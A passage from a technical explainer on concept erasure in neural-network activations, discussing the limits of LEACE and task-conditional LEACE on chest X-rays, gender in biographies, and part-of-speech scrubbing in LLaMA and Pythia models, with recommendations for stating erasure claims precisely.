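Keeping the most bits doesn't guarantee that the activations stay useful. In the example with equal probabilities, the limit is the same whether the edit pairs a female nurse with a male nurse or with a male surgeon. With the second pairing, nobody could tell from the output whether someone was a nurse or a surgeon.

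When the concept and the task are correlated, perfect erasure must also reduce performance on the task. In the chest X-rays that He and colleagues studied, 88 percent of images with a chest tube show a collapsed lung, compared with 11 percent of images without one. Diagnoses made from perfectly erased activations must be positive at the same rate in both groups, so the error rates in the two groups must add up to at least 77 percent.

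This probably also explains part of another result from Akbari and colleagues. When they skewed the tweets so that 80 percent of the happy ones and 20 percent of the sad ones were in African-American English, hiding dialect reduced sentiment accuracy more. They attribute this to a biased estimate of the dependence, but some loss is unavoidable on such a sample even with a perfect estimate.

### Readers who know the task label

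A hidden attribute can become readable again when the reader learns something else. Deleting X₁ hides the sign of X₁X₂ completely, but anyone who later learns the sign of X₁ can combine it with X₂ to recover the sign of the product.

A hospital's partners may be in this position, since they often have the diagnosis as well as the activations. He and colleagues prove that linear erasure can't fully protect against both kinds of reader. Suppose the average activation within each diagnosis is the same with and without a tube: m₁ for a collapsed lung and m₀ otherwise. The average over all images with a tube is then 0.88m₁ + 0.12m₀, and the average over the others is 0.11m₁ + 0.89m₀. These differ by 0.77(m₁ − m₀), so they are equal only if m₁ = m₀, in which case no linear reader can detect a collapsed lung either.

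He and colleagues tested this on 19,237 X-rays with RAD-DINO, a model trained on chest images. They compared LEACE with a version that removes the two differences of averages within diagnoses, which they call task-conditional LEACE. The table gives AUROC on new patients. Each tube figure comes from whichever reader, linear or nonlinear, did better on validation data.

| What the reader predicts | No edit | LEACE | Task-conditional LEACE |
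|---|---|---|---|
| Tube, from activations alone | 0.934 | 0.804 | 0.857 |
| Tube, among images with the same diagnosis | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |
| Collapsed lung, linear reader | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
| Collapsed lung, nonlinear reader | 0.918 | 0.897 | 0.903 |

The second row shows that after LEACE, the activations still contain information about the tube beyond what the diagnosis provides. An auditor might miss this by comparing only the separate AUROCs, since the activations alone predict the tube with an AUROC of 0.804, below the 0.886 for the diagnosis alone.

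Task-conditional LEACE avoids most of the damage that LEACE does to linear diagnosis, but it works no better than LEACE against nonlinear readers. It works better against linear readers when the eraser is fitted on the released images, which removes estimation error. With that fitting, a linear reader given the diagnosis scored 0.564 and 0.530 in the two diagnosis groups after LEACE, and 0.502 and 0.483 after task-conditional LEACE.

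Another defence subtracts the average difference between images with and without a tube, using each image's own tube label. This made the tube easier for a nonlinear reader to detect. Among images with the same diagnosis, the reader's AUROC was 0.066 to 0.142 higher than with no edit, depending on the model.

The medical evidence comes from one pair of attributes, and each test set had only 34 images with a tube but no collapsed lung. In the face photographs, most pairs of attributes were only weakly associated, and the task-conditional version's benefit for the task was not statistically significant over all pairs taken together.

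Gender in the biographies behaves similarly. For each profession, *LEACE* measures the gap between how often a classifier correctly identifies the profession for men and for women. Erasing gender reduced the average gap from 0.198 to 0.084. Retraining the classifier on the edited activations raised it again to 0.158, while overall accuracy rose only from 77.3 to 78.1 percent. Linear guardedness equalises men and women overall but not within each profession, so a retrained classifier can still treat men and women within a profession differently.

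### Later layers can rebuild the concept

A concept erased at one layer can reappear in the next. If a network contains the four ReLU neurons described earlier, it can turn an unreadable pair of signs into a direction that any linear probe can find. Attention can also bring in information about the concept from neighbouring words.

*LEACE* therefore tests erasure at every layer, a procedure it calls *concept scrubbing*. The researchers fit an eraser at the first layer, pass the edited activations to the second, fit another eraser there, and continue through the last layer. Fitting all the erasers on the unedited network could fail because each edit changes what later layers receive. They used about four million tokens to fit the erasers for parts of speech and another four million to test them.

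The table gives the error in predicting text, in bits per byte. The control removes random subspaces of the same rank, and the last column is for a predictor that uses only how common each token is.

| Model | No edit | Random subspaces erased | Parts of speech erased | Token frequencies only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-30B | 0.62 | 0.62 | 1.96 | 2.90 |
| Pythia-160M | 0.90 | 0.99 | 2.79 | 2.66 |
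| Pythia-1.4B | 0.70 | 0.72 | 2.25 | 2.66 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 0.64 | 0.66 | 3.57 | 2.66 |
| Pythia-12B | 0.62 | 0.63 | 3.20 | 2.66 |

The gap between the two kinds of erasure is good evidence that these models rely on linearly readable information about parts of speech, but it is a poor measure of how much they rely on it. Three of the Pythia models ended up worse than a predictor that ignores context, which is hard to explain by the loss of that information alone. The edits probably also gave later layers activations unlike any that occurred in training.

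Scrubbing also leaves nonlinear traces in place. Each block of layers can still rebuild the concept and use it internally before the next eraser removes the linear part of the result.

### What an erasure claim has to specify

After LEACE erases a yes/no label for the chest tube from RAD-DINO's final-layer activations, no linear model that sees only those activations can predict the label better than a constant guess. This guarantee holds under any convex loss, but only on the roughly 11,000 X-rays used to fit the eraser. The claim "We removed the chest tube from the activations" is much broader and too vague to check.

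A claim that a concept has been erased should specify the class of readers it covers, including any information they have besides the activations, such as the diagnosis. It should also say how the labels were coded, because numbering the weekdays from 1 to 7 left four of them identifiable, while one-hot labels left none. It should name the layer, the data and the number of examples used to fit the eraser, and say whether anyone will run the rest of the network on the edited activations. It should report separately how well newly trained readers do on examples that weren't used to fit the eraser.
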